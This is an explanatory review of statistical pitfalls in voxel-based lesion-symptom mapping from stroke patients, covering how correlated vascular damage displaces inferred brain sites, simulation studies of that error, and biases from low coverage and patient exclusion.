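# Statistical Pitfalls of Lesion-Symptom Mapping from Non-Random Brain Damage

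## How lesion-symptom mapping works and what it assumes

Lesion-symptom mapping infers what a part of the brain does from the difficulties of people who have lost it. Researchers scan a group of patients, mark the destroyed tissue in each brain (the lesion), measure an ability such as speech or attention, and look for places where damage goes together with a loss of that ability (the deficit). In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca used the same reasoning to connect the lost speech of a patient known as "Tan" with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere, and much of early neurology rests on single cases of this kind. Today's studies pool dozens or hundreds of patients and run a statistical test at each of thousands of points in the brain. But like Broca, today's researchers don't choose where the damage occurs. Most of it comes from strokes, which follow the arteries, and there is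 no particular reason to expect the layout of the arteries to match the layout of functions.

### Why damage counts as evidence

Functional brain imaging records signals, such as changes in blood oxygen, while people perform a task. A region can be active during the task without being necessary for it. Damage permits a stronger inference, because if a region is destroyed and an ability is lost, and nothing else has changed, then the ability needed that region. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, argue that only such disruption can show necessity. Magnetic or electrical stimulation through the skull can disrupt healthy tissue, but the effects are short-lived and reach only accessible parts of the cortex. Only naturally occurring lesions can provide this evidence across the whole brain. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of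 lesion-deficit mapping*, call lesion mapping "the highest court of appeal" between competing theories of brain function and conclude that it ought to meet the strictest standards of inference.

Most of the lesions come from strokes. A stroke is a sudden failure of the blood supply to part of the brain, usually because a clot blocks an artery (an ischaemic stroke) and less often because a vessel bursts (a haemorrhagic stroke). Nearly 12 million people have a new stroke each year, according to the World Stroke Organization, as reported in Xtalks' *World Stroke Day 2025* (2025).

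Neurologists divide the brain into vascular territories, each the tissue that one artery supplies. The anterior cerebral artery supplies the inner faces of the frontal and parietal lobes, along the midline. The middle cerebral artery supplies most of the outer surface of the hemisphere, including the classical language regions on the left, and sends small branches into the deep grey matter. The posterior cerebral artery supplies the back of the brain, the underside of the temporal lobe and much of the thalamus, and the vertebral and basilar arteries supply the brainstem and cerebellum. Liu, Hsu and colleagues drew the borders in their *Digital 3D Brain MRI Arterial Territories Atlas* (2023) from the lesions of 1,298 patients, each with a stroke confined to one territory. The stroke was in the middle cerebral territory in 763 patients, the posterior in 359, the vertebro-basilar in 147 and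 the anterior in 29. The average lesion destroyed about 8% of its territory. A stroke therefore usually destroys one connected piece of a territory, and the location of that piece depends on which branch of the artery failed.

Researchers rely on stroke only partly because it is common. De Haan and Karnath, in *A hitchhiker's guide to lesion-behaviour mapping*, counted 181 lesion studies published between 1995 and 2015 and found that 66.3% used stroke patients, compared with 10.5% for traumatic brain injury and 5.5% for tumours. A stroke is sudden, so patients can be tested before the brain has had time to reorganise, and the dead tissue has a visible edge on a scan. Head injuries also tear nerve fibres across the brain, and most of these tears are too small to show on scans. The most common malignant brain tumours spread into tissue well beyond their visible border, while tissue inside the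 border sometimes still works. They also grow slowly enough for other regions to take over the lost functions.

### From scan to map

Before 2003, researchers mostly overlaid the lesions of impaired patients and looked for the area they shared. Such an overlay tends to pick out the regions that strokes damage most often, so later studies subtracted the overlay of unimpaired patients. If 90% of impaired patients and 50% of unimpaired patients have damage at some point in the brain, the difference there is 40 percentage points. Subtraction describes the sample but includes no statistical test, and it requires dividing patients into two groups even when the ability being studied is graded.

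Voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping (VLSM) replaced the subtraction with a statistical test at every voxel, a small cube of the three-dimensional image, often 1 or 2 mm on a side. First, a trained rater outlines the lesion on each slice of the scan or corrects a software-generated outline.

Brains differ in size and shape, so software next aligns each scan to a standard template, first by shifting, rotating and scaling the whole image and then by warping it locally. The lesion disrupts this alignment because its abnormal brightness matches nothing in the template. To prevent this, the software can leave the lesion out of the calculation or temporarily fill it with mirror-image tissue from the healthy hemisphere. After alignment, a given voxel corresponds to roughly the same anatomy in everyone.

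For $n$ patients and $p$ voxels, let $X$ be an $n \times p$ matrix in which $x_{ij}=1$ if the lesion of patient $i$ covers voxel $j$ and $x_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Each row describes one patient's lesion, and each column shows which patients have damage at one voxel. Let $y$ be the vector of deficits, where $y_i$ is the score of patient $i$ and larger values mean worse performance.

At each voxel $j$ the analyst splits the patients into those with damage there, $D_j$, and those spared, $S_j$, and compares their scores. The traditional comparison is the two-sample t-test:

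$$t_j=\frac{\bar y_{D_j}-\bar y_{S_j}}{s_j\sqrt{1/n_{D_j}+1/n_{S_j}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two group averages, $s_j$ is the pooled spread of scores within the groups, and $n_{D_j}$ and $n_{S_j}$ are the group sizes. Clinical scores are often lopsided, since most unimpaired patients sit near the top of the scale, and de Haan and Karnath recommend a rank-based alternative, the Brunner-Munzel test, in such cases. For a deficit that is simply present or absent, analysts use a test on a two-by-two table of counts. Whatever the test, it uses one column of $X$ and ignores all the others, and the procedure is for that reason "mass-univariate". (A multivariate model fits many columns together.)

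Running thousands of tests will produce false positives. At the usual 5% error rate, 100 independent tests yield five false positives on average and have a 99.4% chance of yielding at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which is very strict when neighbouring voxels are nearly identical. Permutation testing is less conservative. The analyst randomly reassigns the values of $y$ among the patients several thousand times, repeats every test each time, and records the largest statistic across the brain. A voxel in the real data counts only if its statistic exceeds 95% of those maxima. A third method, false discovery rate control, tolerates some false positives but limits their expected share of the positive results. Although all three methods guard against chance associations, none removes a voxel whose association with the deficit is real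 but indirect.

The map then shows the voxels that survive, and the researcher identifies their locations using an anatomical atlas. De Haan and Karnath stress that all surviving voxels count equally, but many papers still report a single location, either the peak or the centre of the cluster.

### The founding study

*Voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping* (Bates, Wilson and colleagues, 2003) introduced the method in a study of 101 people with left-hemisphere strokes and some impairment of speech or language, all tested at least a year after the stroke. A neurologist who did not know the patients' clinical status drew the lesions onto templates. The study used two measures from a standard test, the Western Aphasia Battery. Fluency combines articulation, word-finding and sentence production, and auditory comprehension averages scores for yes/no questions, word recognition and carrying out spoken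 commands.

The broad result fitted a century of neurology, with fluency depending on tissue further forward and comprehension on tissue further back, but the specific regions differed. Textbooks tied fluent speech to Broca's area, in the lower frontal lobe, and comprehension to Wernicke's area, in the upper temporal lobe. In the new maps, fluency suffered most from damage to the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and to a fibre bundle in the parietal white matter. Comprehension suffered most from damage to the middle temporal gyrus, just below Wernicke's area, but damage to prefrontal and parietal cortex also impaired it.

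Bates and colleagues recognized that an area might emerge because of "highly correlated lesions some distance away". The insula, for example, could appear important only because damage there often accompanies damage to Broca's area. They tested this by picking one voxel at the centre of each of the four regions and repeating the analysis while controlling for damage to that voxel. The insula still mattered for fluency after they controlled for Broca's area, but Broca's area mattered little after they controlled for the insula. The middle temporal gyrus likewise still mattered after they controlled for Wernicke's area.

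This check was sensible but limited. It used a single voxel to represent a whole region, and a lesion can destroy much of Broca's area while missing its centre. It also adjusted for only one named competitor at a time, not for all the other tissue that tends to be damaged along with the insula. The fluency and comprehension maps also correlated at 0.59 across voxels, which Bates and colleagues took as a sign that some areas might support language functions common to both. But both maps were computed from the same $X$, so they could resemble each other because the same voxels tend to be damaged together.

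### When a map can be read causally

VLSM maps are used to infer which tissue damage caused a deficit, but the data are observational, as Sperber and Umarova (2024) point out in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*. A lesion resembles an experimental intervention on the brain, but no experimenter assigned it.

Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, write the field's shared model as $Y=\Omega(M\circ X)$. Here $M$ marks the tissue that truly matters, $M\circ X$ is its overlap with the lesion, and $\Omega$ is whatever rule turns overlap into a deficit. Take the simplest rule, in which damage at voxel $k$ adds a fixed amount $\beta_k$ to the deficit (zero for irrelevant tissue), and let $e_i$ stand for everything else that affects the score of patient $i$. The difference between damaged and spared patients that VLSM should expect to find at voxel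 $j$ is then

$$\beta_j+\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_k\,\big[P(x_k{=}1\mid x_j{=}1)-P(x_k{=}1\mid x_j{=}0)\big]+\big[E(e\mid x_j{=}1)-E(e\mid x_j{=}0)\big]$$

Only $\beta_j$ is the effect of damage at $j$. For the map to show causes, the other two terms have to vanish.

The middle term is zero if damage at one voxel is independent of damage at the others. Suppose instead that damage to voxel B has no effect on the score, that damage to voxel A lowers it by 10 points, and that A is damaged in 80% of patients with damage at B but in only 10% of the rest. B will then appear to cause a 7-point deficit. The term can also be negative. In *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (2023), Moore, Demeyere and colleagues describe a hypothetical language study in which right-hemisphere damage appears to be associated with better performance. Every patient in the sample has a lesion, so those with lesions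 on the right probably have intact language regions on the left.

VLSM took its statistics from functional imaging, which does not have this problem in the same form. Two voxels can be damaged together simply because the same artery supplies them. In functional imaging, the blood-oxygen signal arises in vessels much finer than a voxel, so two voxels that are active together are plausibly working together.

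The last term is zero if damage at $j$ is unrelated to other causes of the deficit, but there is reason to doubt this too. In *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026) examined 183 patients with recent strokes. Age, sex and high blood pressure each correlated both with damage in scattered parts of the brain and with scores on a figure-copying test. The correlations with damage location were modest (the strongest for sex was 0.23), and some may be due to chance in this sample, but even chance correlations affect the map computed from it.

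The method also requires that enough patients have damage to the relevant tissue and enough do not. If no patient or every patient has damage at voxel $j$, one of the two groups is empty and $t_j$ is undefined. If one group is very small, the test loses power. With 100 patients, a split of 5 against 95 makes the standard error about 2.3 times as large as an even split does. If two voxels are damaged in exactly the same patients, their columns in $X$ and their statistics are identical, and no analysis of those patients can distinguish them.

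Xu and colleagues imagine a disease, very unlike stroke, that would satisfy all of these assumptions by killing single voxels at random, evenly across the brain. VLSM would work well for such a disease. Mapping a function that depended on either of two areas would take more patients, because damage to one area would add noise to the comparison at the other, but the map would still converge on the right areas as the sample grew.

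### Simulated deficits on real lesions

How much the departures matter is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because there is no independent record of which tissue a human ability requires. Lesion mapping was supposed to provide that record. Functional imaging cannot supply it because it does not test necessity, and stimulation cannot trace the exact boundary of a critical region, especially a deep one. Predicting patients' deficits accurately does not prove that the localization is correct either, because a voxel the ability does not need predicts the deficit as well as a critical voxel if the two are always damaged together.

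Researchers address this problem with ground-truth simulations. They take $X$ from real patients, choose a critical site, and compute an artificial deficit $y$ from each lesion's overlap with that site. They then run VLSM on $X$ and the artificial $y$ as they would in any study, and compare the resulting map with the site they chose.

Mah and colleagues simulated deficits in 581 stroke patients using their real lesions. In the simplest version, a patient had the deficit if the lesion covered one chosen voxel, and they repeated this for each of the 90,469 voxels that at least four lesions had hit. In a more realistic version, the site was a Brodmann area, a numbered region in a standard map of the cortex, and a patient who had lost at least a fifth of it had a 90% chance of the deficit. They measured each map's error as the distance and direction from the true site to the centre of the significant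 cluster. If collateral damage were random, these errors would point in all directions and average out to zero.

In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (2026), Moore, Rorden and colleagues scaled up this design, running 384,780 simulated analyses on the lesions of 959 patients. They used 671 spherical target sites, each 4.2 cubic centimetres, and set each patient's simulated deficit equal to the share of the sphere destroyed. They measured how much of the target each map covered, how many of the map's significant voxels lay outside the target, and the Dice coefficient, an index of overlap that penalises both kinds of error.

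The approach has the advantage of using real patients' lesions, so the correlations within $X$ are realistic. But every result depends on the rule that generated $y$, and real deficits surely follow more complicated rules. Mah and colleagues argue that because their rules are easier than the real ones, the true error can only be larger. That seems likely but isn't proven, because errors from two sources can point in different directions and partly cancel. Even under the single-voxel rule, the easiest case they could construct, the average map was centred about 16 mm from the true location.

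## Correlated damage moves the inferred site

Mislocalization is a systematic displacement of the inferred critical site from the true one, repeated in study after study. It arises because a stroke that destroys tissue an ability needs usually causes collateral damage to other tissue. Strokes follow arteries, so this other tissue tends to be the same across patients. An average error of 16 mm would be tolerable if its direction varied between studies, because pooling their maps would then locate the true site.

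### How irrelevant tissue comes out ahead

Mah and colleagues introduce the problem with a schematic drawing of two areas, and adding numbers to it shows how far wrong a map can go. Suppose that an ability depends on area A, that damage to either half of A (call the halves A1 and A2) abolishes it, and that the neighbouring area B plays no part. Of 100 stroke patients, 20 have lesions covering A1 and B, 20 have lesions covering A2 and B, 5 have damage to B alone, and 55 have damage elsewhere. The deficit therefore appears in 40 patients. A mass-univariate analysis tests each area separately, using these counts:

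| | Deficit | No deficit |
|---|---|---|
| A1 damaged | 20 | 0 |
| A1 spared | 20 | 60 |
| B damaged | 40 | 5 |
| B spared | 0 | 55 |

The table for A2 is the same as the table for A1. The phi coefficient measures the strength of association in a two-by-two table on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect match. If the first row holds the counts $a$ and $b$ and the second row $c$ and $d$, then

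$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

This gives about 0.61 for both A1 and A2, and about 0.90 for B. B has by far the strongest association with losing the ability, even though it plays no role in it.

This happens because each half of A weakens the measured effect of the other. Every patient with damage to A1 has the deficit, but so do 20 of the 80 patients whose A1 is intact, because their lesions cover A2. The difference in deficit rate between damaged and spared patients at A1 is therefore 100% minus 25%, or 75 percentage points, although the true effect of damage there is 100. Damage to B has no true effect, but 20 of the 45 patients with damage to B also have damage to A1, another 20 have damage to A2, and no patient with an intact B has either. A1 and A2 damage each add about 44 points to the difference at B, for a total of 89.

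The five patients with damage to B alone and no deficit are evidence against B. A separate test at B counts them as five exceptions among 45 patients and does not account for the other 40 all having damage to A as well. If those five had gone to a different hospital, damage to B would have matched the deficit perfectly. The sample would need 24 such patients instead of five, with the number of lesions elsewhere falling to 36, to bring B down to the level of A1.

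In general, irrelevant tissue outranks critical tissue when strokes hit it more uniformly across the affected patients than they hit any one part of the critical tissue. The effect grows as the critical area becomes larger relative to the units of the analysis. If a share $\pi$ of patients have the deficit, and each of them has damage to exactly one of $k$ equal parts of A, then each part has

$$\phi=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{k-\pi}}$$

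With $\pi=0.4$, this is 0.61 for two parts, as above, and 0.25 for ten. With ten parts, each part is damaged in only four patients, and a test there gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02, which is far too large to survive correction for thousands of voxels. B is still at 0.90. The corrected map would show B and no part of A. Mah and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both warn of this outcome for functions that depend on a region larger than a voxel.

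Analysing large regions instead of voxels helps only when the region boundaries follow the function, and lesion mapping is meant to discover those boundaries. Merging A1 and A2 would fix the example, since damage to "any part of A" matches the deficit exactly. But if the analyst's atlas joined A2 to B, the combined region would have damage in 45 patients and a phi of 0.90, and no method applied afterwards could tell which part of it mattered. In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a letter replying to a commentary that had used large regions, Nachev (2014) objects that such regions hide the error instead of removing it, as joining A2 to B would here.

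### How large the error is on real lesions

The example was designed to make the method fail. To find out whether real strokes are stereotyped enough to cause comparable trouble, Mah and colleagues examined the pattern of lesions in actual patients. Their 581 patients had come to University College London Hospitals with suspected acute stroke. The researchers included every case in which a radiologist had reported an ischaemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging, a type of MRI that shows fresh strokes clearly, and the damage was at least 216 cubic millimetres, measured in voxels 2 mm on a side. For each patient, they kept only the hemisphere with the larger lesion, and they flipped images where necessary so that all the lesions lay on the same side.

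In each of the 90,469 single-voxel models, Fisher's exact test was run at every voxel. This test calculates how often a two-by-two table at least as lopsided as the observed one would arise if damage and deficit were unrelated. The voxels that passed a 1% threshold after Bonferroni correction were kept, and an arrow was drawn from the true voxel to the centre of mass of the resulting cluster. In these models, a patient has the deficit if and only if the chosen voxel is damaged, so each map shows which voxels strokes tend to damage along with that one. The arrow shows how far, and in which direction, this associated damage moves the cluster's centre from the true voxel.

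In the Brodmann-area models, each site also included the white matter directly beneath it. Nobody knows how much of an area a stroke must destroy before the area fails, so the researchers varied this threshold from 5% to 60% in steps of five percentage points. The main version used 20%.

| What the invented deficit depended on | Error measured to | Mean error (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
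| One voxel | Centre of mass | 15.7 | 9.15 |
| A fifth of a Brodmann area | Centre of mass | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| A fifth of a Brodmann area | Peak voxel | 15.2 | 18.2 |
| 5% to 60% of a Brodmann area | Centre of mass | 13.6 | 3.1 (between thresholds) |

An error of this size is enough to put a function in the wrong lobe, in the wrong Brodmann area, or in white matter instead of cortex. For Brodmann areas, the standard deviation of the error exceeds its mean. Since a distance cannot be negative, the map must have been fairly accurate for many areas and several centimetres out for others. The average is therefore a poor guide to the error in any particular published result.

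### Where the arrows point

The arrows formed groups that matched the branches of the middle cerebral, anterior cerebral and posterior arteries, even though the analysis included no information about blood vessels. Sites in the cortex moved inwards to the deep white matter, and sites in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes moved towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches. Mah and colleagues judged the match with the arteries by eye, but other studies of lesion patterns make it plausible.

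*Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour in post-stroke aphasia* (Zhao, Halai and Lambon Ralph, 2020) applied principal component analysis to the lesions of 70 people with lasting language problems after a left-hemisphere stroke. This method finds sets of voxels that tend to be damaged or spared together across patients. It extracted 20 components. Most of the interpretable ones resembled the territories of individual branches of the middle cerebral artery, as anatomists had drawn them decades earlier, and others lay along the borders between major arteries. The comparison was made by eye because the old drawings do not exist in a three-dimensional form that software could match.

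The other piece of evidence comes from *Improving and validating methods in lesion behaviour mapping* (Sperber, 2018), which describes 439 patients with acute right-hemisphere strokes who were not selected for any symptom. Their lesions overlapped most in the centre of the middle cerebral artery territory, in the insula, the putamen (a deep grey-matter structure) and the part of the temporal lobe that first receives sound.

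The anatomy suggests why the inferred site should drift inwards. A clot near the trunk of the middle cerebral artery can starve both the deep tissue around it and the cortex further along, whereas a clot in an outer branch starves only one patch of cortex. Large strokes in different patients may therefore damage different parts of the cortex but the same deep tissue. The deep tissue corresponds to B in the worked example, and the patches of cortex to A1 and A2.

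Nachev says the error is big enough to explain "the surfeit of white matter localisations now crowding the literature". It could explain some of them, but white matter damage can also cause deficits in its own right by cutting the fibres between intact regions. Moore and colleagues, in their guide to lesion mapping, describe many cognitive deficits as disconnections of this kind. A white matter cluster may therefore mark either a severed connection or a cortical site that the analysis has mislocated, and the univariate map looks much the same in both cases.

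That guide accepts that univariate analysis of stroke lesions is biased towards tissue near the trunks of arteries. It adds that other conditions have their own biases. Primary brain tumours are more common in the frontal and temporal lobes, and damage from head injuries is also uneven, in patterns that may differ between samples. Studying a different disease would therefore change the direction in which the inferred site shifts, but would not eliminate the shift.

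### Why more patients and more studies do not help

Collecting more data, the usual response to a doubtful result, would not correct the inferred site in the worked example. Ten times as many patients with the same mixture of lesions would leave every phi coefficient unchanged and only strengthen the statistical evidence. The chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table equals the number of patients times $\phi^2$, so it would rise from 37.5 to 375 for A1 and from 81.5 to 815 for B. A1 might come first by chance in a small sample, but a large sample makes it almost certain that B will.

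A larger sample also allows weaker associations to reach significance. With about 90,000 tests, the threshold Mah and colleagues used corresponds to a chi-squared value of roughly 28. A voxel therefore needs a phi of about 0.53 to appear on the map in a study of 100 patients, 0.22 in a study of 581, and 0.12 in a study of 2,000. Damage to nearly all the tissue in a vascular territory correlates somewhat with damage to the critical site, so the cluster spreads as the sample grows.

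In the 2026 simulations by Moore and colleagues, maps from larger samples covered more of the true target, but a larger share of their significant voxels lay outside it, and the overall overlap score fell. Increasing the number of lesions at the target itself, however, improved all three measures. Patients whose strokes lie elsewhere mostly add statistical power, while patients with damage at the target also help to show where it ends.

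Mah and colleagues argue more strongly that larger numbers cannot reduce mislocalization and can only amplify it. This overstates the case for total error. Moore and colleagues report that an earlier simulation study by Ivanova and colleagues found that results moved closer to the true site as samples grew. The two findings are compatible because a map from a small study contains both random error and bias, and adding patients reduces only the random error. The total error therefore falls towards a minimum set by the pattern of lesions, not towards zero.

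Replication has the same weakness. A second team in another country will study patients whose arteries branch in roughly the same way, so their map will be displaced in roughly the same direction. Agreement between research groups normally counts as strong evidence because independent groups are unlikely to make the same chance error, but here the groups are likely to share the error, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. Pooling published maps in a meta-analysis doesn't remove the shared error, and Mah and colleagues note that their own sample was already about ten times the size of most in the field.

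A displaced map can still predict accurately. Xu and colleagues explain that predictions start to fail only when the collateral damage is common but not universal, because some patients then have damage to the critical site without the usual collateral damage, and a map centred on the wrong tissue misclassifies them. Accuracy is therefore highest when the bias is either absent or complete, and lowest somewhere in between.

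A sample in which the critical tissue and its neighbours are not damaged together would help. Mah and colleagues suggest studying small, non-overlapping lesions that cause little collateral damage. Such lesions are rare and cluster in a few places, so they could support studies of only some regions. They also suggest using lesions only to choose between sites that functional imaging has already proposed. This narrows the candidates, but they point out that imaging may not have proposed the right ones. They prefer multivariate models to either approach.

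### Why reversing the arrows fails

The field of arrows seems to offer a simpler remedy. If maps of a function at one location are known to land 15 mm inwards, one could move every published result 15 mm outwards.

This correction would work only if the function depended on a single voxel, as it does in the models that produced the arrows. A function with a different layout has a different error, so the researcher would have to know the layout to choose the right correction, and finding the layout was the purpose of the study. Mah and colleagues illustrate this with picture naming, which earlier lesion studies had placed at various points along the temporal lobe. They simulated a deficit that followed damage to either of two areas, one at the front tip of the lobe and one towards the back of its outer side. The centre of the resulting map fell in neither area. It was much closer to the front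 area, although that was the smaller of the two, probably because damage varies less from patient to patient close to the middle cerebral artery. They found a similar displacement with two areas thought to be involved in spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. Applying the single-voxel correction to either map would still give a wrong location.

Even for functions that depend on a single voxel, the reversal would be incomplete, because no rule could separate voxels that the same strokes always destroy together. The arrows are also specific to one set of patients. A study of people with language problems, or one that excludes small strokes, has a different mixture of lesions and would need its own field of arrows.

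### How far the simulations can be trusted

The headline distance of 15.7 mm runs from the true voxel to the middle of the significant cluster, so it depends partly on summarizing a whole cluster by one point. In the single-voxel models, the cluster always contains the true voxel, as Mah and colleagues acknowledge. The true voxel also matches the deficit perfectly by construction, so no other voxel can have a stronger association with the deficit, though some may tie. In that sense the map includes the right place, but it also includes a great deal of other tissue, mostly on one side, which shifts the middle of the cluster away from the true voxel.

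Mah and colleagues argue in their defence that researchers do read maps in this way. They also measured the error to the peak, and it fell only from 15.9 to 15.2 mm. This answers the objection well for the Brodmann models, where the peak can lie in irrelevant tissue. It does not settle the matter for single voxels, because they did not report a peak distance for them.

A smaller study gives some idea of what that distance might be. Moore, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of lesion mapping analyses based on CT versus MR imaging in stroke*, ran single-voxel simulations on 85 patients who had had both CT and MRI scans. They measured the distance from the true voxel to the peak, which was typically a group of about 200 tied voxels, each 1 mm across. It averaged 4.4 mm with the CT lesions and 13.9 mm with the MRI lesions. Among the voxels that both analyses could test, it was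 about 4.5 mm for each, so the longer distances came from tissue that only the MRI analysis covered. When they measured to the centre of mass instead, the CT average rose to 7.6 mm. Larger clusters had larger displacements. These analyses controlled for lesion size and used far fewer patients, so the figures are not directly comparable with 15.7 mm, but they suggest that a good part of that number reflects cluster size.

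A better test measures how much of the map is wrong, rather than distances. In the univariate analyses by Moore and colleagues (2026), an average of 96.2% of the significant voxels lay outside the target. Some of those analyses excluded tissue that few lesions had reached, so they could not have found certain targets. When they excluded nothing, 99.8% of the significant maps overlapped the target, but 94% of the significant voxels were still outside it. The targets were only about the size of a large grape, which makes high percentages easier to reach. Even so, the map usually contains the true site without showing where it is, so the objection about single-point summaries changes the description of the problem more than its seriousness.

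One objection is that the deficits were invented. Real deficits could not have been used to measure the error, because their true sites are unknown. Mah and colleagues add that the error varies too much across the brain for any single real deficit to represent it, and their standard deviations support this.

A related worry is that a yes-or-no deficit is cruder than the graded scores clinics record. Nachev replies that measuring behaviour more finely cannot remove correlations between lesions, which form regardless of behaviour. The 2026 simulations mostly support him. With graded scores, 95.8% of significant voxels fell outside the target, compared with 98.2% when Moore and colleagues reduced the same scores to impaired or unimpaired. Some of that small improvement may have come from correcting for lesion size, which was possible only in the graded analyses. The original study made no such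 correction, and critics have argued that it therefore exaggerated the bias.

Finally, the 581 strokes were folded onto one hemisphere, which makes them unlike any real patient group. Mah and colleagues argue that the arteries show no consistent difference between left and right, and that if they did, mixing the two patterns would blur the correlations and shrink the effect. That is reasonable, but folding also roughly doubles the number of lesions compared with a study of one hemisphere. A larger sample lets more weakly associated tissue into the cluster, so folding could lengthen some of the arrows too.

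Zhao and colleagues ran nearly the same procedure without folding on their 70 patients, who all had left-hemisphere damage and were at least a year past their stroke. The mean error was 16.3 mm for single voxels and 22.5 mm for Brodmann areas, so errors of this size can occur without folding. The close match between 16.3 mm and 15.7 mm is partly a coincidence, because they used a more lenient correction for multiple testing, which tends to enlarge clusters.

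They also tried a third kind of invented deficit, which depended on the vascular territories they had extracted from the lesions. The error fell to 13.9 mm. They take this as a sign that analysing patients by territory might improve lesion mapping. But the simulation changed the location of the function, not the method of finding it, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that the maps would be somewhat more accurate if the brain's functions were laid out along its arteries.

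## Which patients and which tissue enter the sample

Correlated damage would displace lesion maps even if researchers tested every stroke patient. In practice they test a small, unrepresentative fraction, which causes three more problems. Strokes rarely damage some tissue, so the sample contains almost no information about it. Many of the worst-affected patients never take part, which hides the effects of their damage. Some studies recruit only people with the symptom of interest, which makes any commonly damaged tissue look responsible for it. Larger samples gradually reduce the first problem, but they don't fix the other two unless recruitment also changes.

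### Tissue that strokes rarely reach

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In lesion mapping, power differs from voxel to voxel because the number of damaged patients does. If a share $q$ of $n$ patients have damage at a voxel, and scores within each group have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between damaged and spared patients is

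$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}}$$

This is smallest, and power therefore greatest, when half the patients have damage there.

*Power in Voxel-based Lesion–Symptom Mapping* (Kimberg, Coslett and Schwartz, 2007) studied 55 patients with left-hemisphere damage. The most frequently damaged voxel was damaged in 25 of them, but a typical voxel was damaged in only 10 or 11. A permutation test with random scores gave a significance threshold of $t=4.35$. For 80% power at that threshold, patients with damage at a voxel must score about 1.4 standard deviations worse than the rest if 25 have damage there, 1.8 if 10 do, and 3.1 if only three do.

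Kimberg and colleagues then mapped the power to detect a realistic effect size, taken from earlier work on word production. Power was adequate over most of the cortex around the groove between the frontal and temporal lobes, but not in the inferior temporal gyrus, lower down the side of the brain. If a study of these patients found no effect in that gyrus, the result would therefore be very weak evidence that no effect exists there.

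An empty area on a published map can mean that the analyst tested the tissue with good power and found no association, tested it with poor power, or never tested it. Most analysts skip voxels where too few patients have damage. In *Structural brain disconnectivity mapping of post-stroke fatigue* (2021), for example, few of the 84 patients had any prefrontal damage, so the study could not show whether such damage causes fatigue. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the paper includes a map of coverage or power. Even then, a significant cluster in one region and none in another does not show that the two regions differ. Showing a difference requires comparing the regions directly, and this comparison has little power when the same patients have damage to both.

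The untested share of the brain can be very large. *The impact of etiology in lesion-symptom mapping* (van Grinsven, Smits and colleagues, 2022) used data from 147 stroke patients to estimate where in the brain a study of at most 200 patients would have a 60% chance of replicating the result. Between 1.1% and 2.4% of the brain met this lenient standard, depending on the memory or fluency test. The patients had small strokes (a median of 5.8 cubic centimetres), and weak links between damage and scores also lower the percentage, so it may be higher in other samples.

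Even in large samples, few patients have damage in some regions. The 2026 simulations by Moore and colleagues began with 759 target spheres, but 88 of these had damage in fewer than three of the 959 patients. Among the targets they could test, the analyses most often missed those at the front of the frontal lobes, at the edges of the cerebellum and along the midline. Coverage of the target improved sharply once more than 50 patients had damage there. Van Grinsven and colleagues cite a pooled study of 2,950 patients in which some regions were damaged in five patients at most. At that rate, a sample would need nearly 30,000 patients to include 50 with damage in such a region.

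### Patients who never reach the analysis

Some patients die before anyone can test them, so the sample contains no one with damage to tissue that people cannot survive losing. Others are too drowsy or confused to consent, or cannot understand the instructions or produce an answer. De Haan and Karnath advise leaving out patients whose bleeding or swelling has pushed the brain out of position, because researchers cannot align their lesions reliably. This is sensible, but it excludes some patients with the largest strokes.

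An invented example shows how these losses affect a map. Sixty patients take a naming test on which a higher score means a worse deficit. Twenty have damage to a frontal area needed for naming, and ten of them score 80 while ten score 30. Another 20 have damage to a temporal area that matters less for naming, and all score 35. The last 20 have damage elsewhere and score 10. Now suppose the ten patients who would score 80 cannot take the test.

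| Damaged minus spared patients | All 60 patients | Without the ten worst |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal area | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| Temporal area | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The apparent effect of frontal damage shrinks by three quarters. The apparent effect of temporal damage is now larger, partly because the patients with the worst frontal damage no longer raise the average of the group with an intact temporal area. Losing severe cases can therefore shift the inferred site as well as weaken the apparent effect. If an analyst has the missing patients' scans and can be confident that the deficit itself made them untestable, one remedy is to give them the worst possible score and use a rank-based test. This remedy is wrong for patients who missed the test because they were deaf or unconscious.

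Some studies exclude such patients. *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks* (2025) examined 110 people within two weeks of a stroke. It excluded those with large cortical strokes who had obvious severe aphasia (a loss of language ability) or severe spatial neglect, although these are extreme forms of the difficulties it aimed to map. In broader stroke research, *Longitudinal plasma interleukin‐6 and post‐stroke cognitive outcomes* (2026) excluded people with significant aphasia and people whom doctors did not expect to survive until follow-up.

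Vaughan and Manning (2023), in *Are People with Aphasia Included in Stroke Trials?*, reviewed 57 trials of rehabilitation, self-management and psychological treatments. At most 107 of the 7,313 participants, or 1.5%, were reported to have aphasia. The true share may be higher, since about a third of the trials had unclear rules on aphasia. A quarter of the trials excluded everyone with aphasia or communication problems, and another 14% excluded people with severe aphasia. These were treatment trials, but lesion studies that depend on consent and spoken instructions face the same obstacle to including people with aphasia.

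Requiring consent can skew a sample even when no rule excludes severe cases. *Barriers Associated with Help-Seeking for Stroke Symptoms Despite Public Awareness Campaigns* (2026) missed some patients with very severe strokes because they could not consent and nobody could consent on their behalf. The patients interviewed had milder strokes on average than the full group of stroke patients admitted during the same periods.

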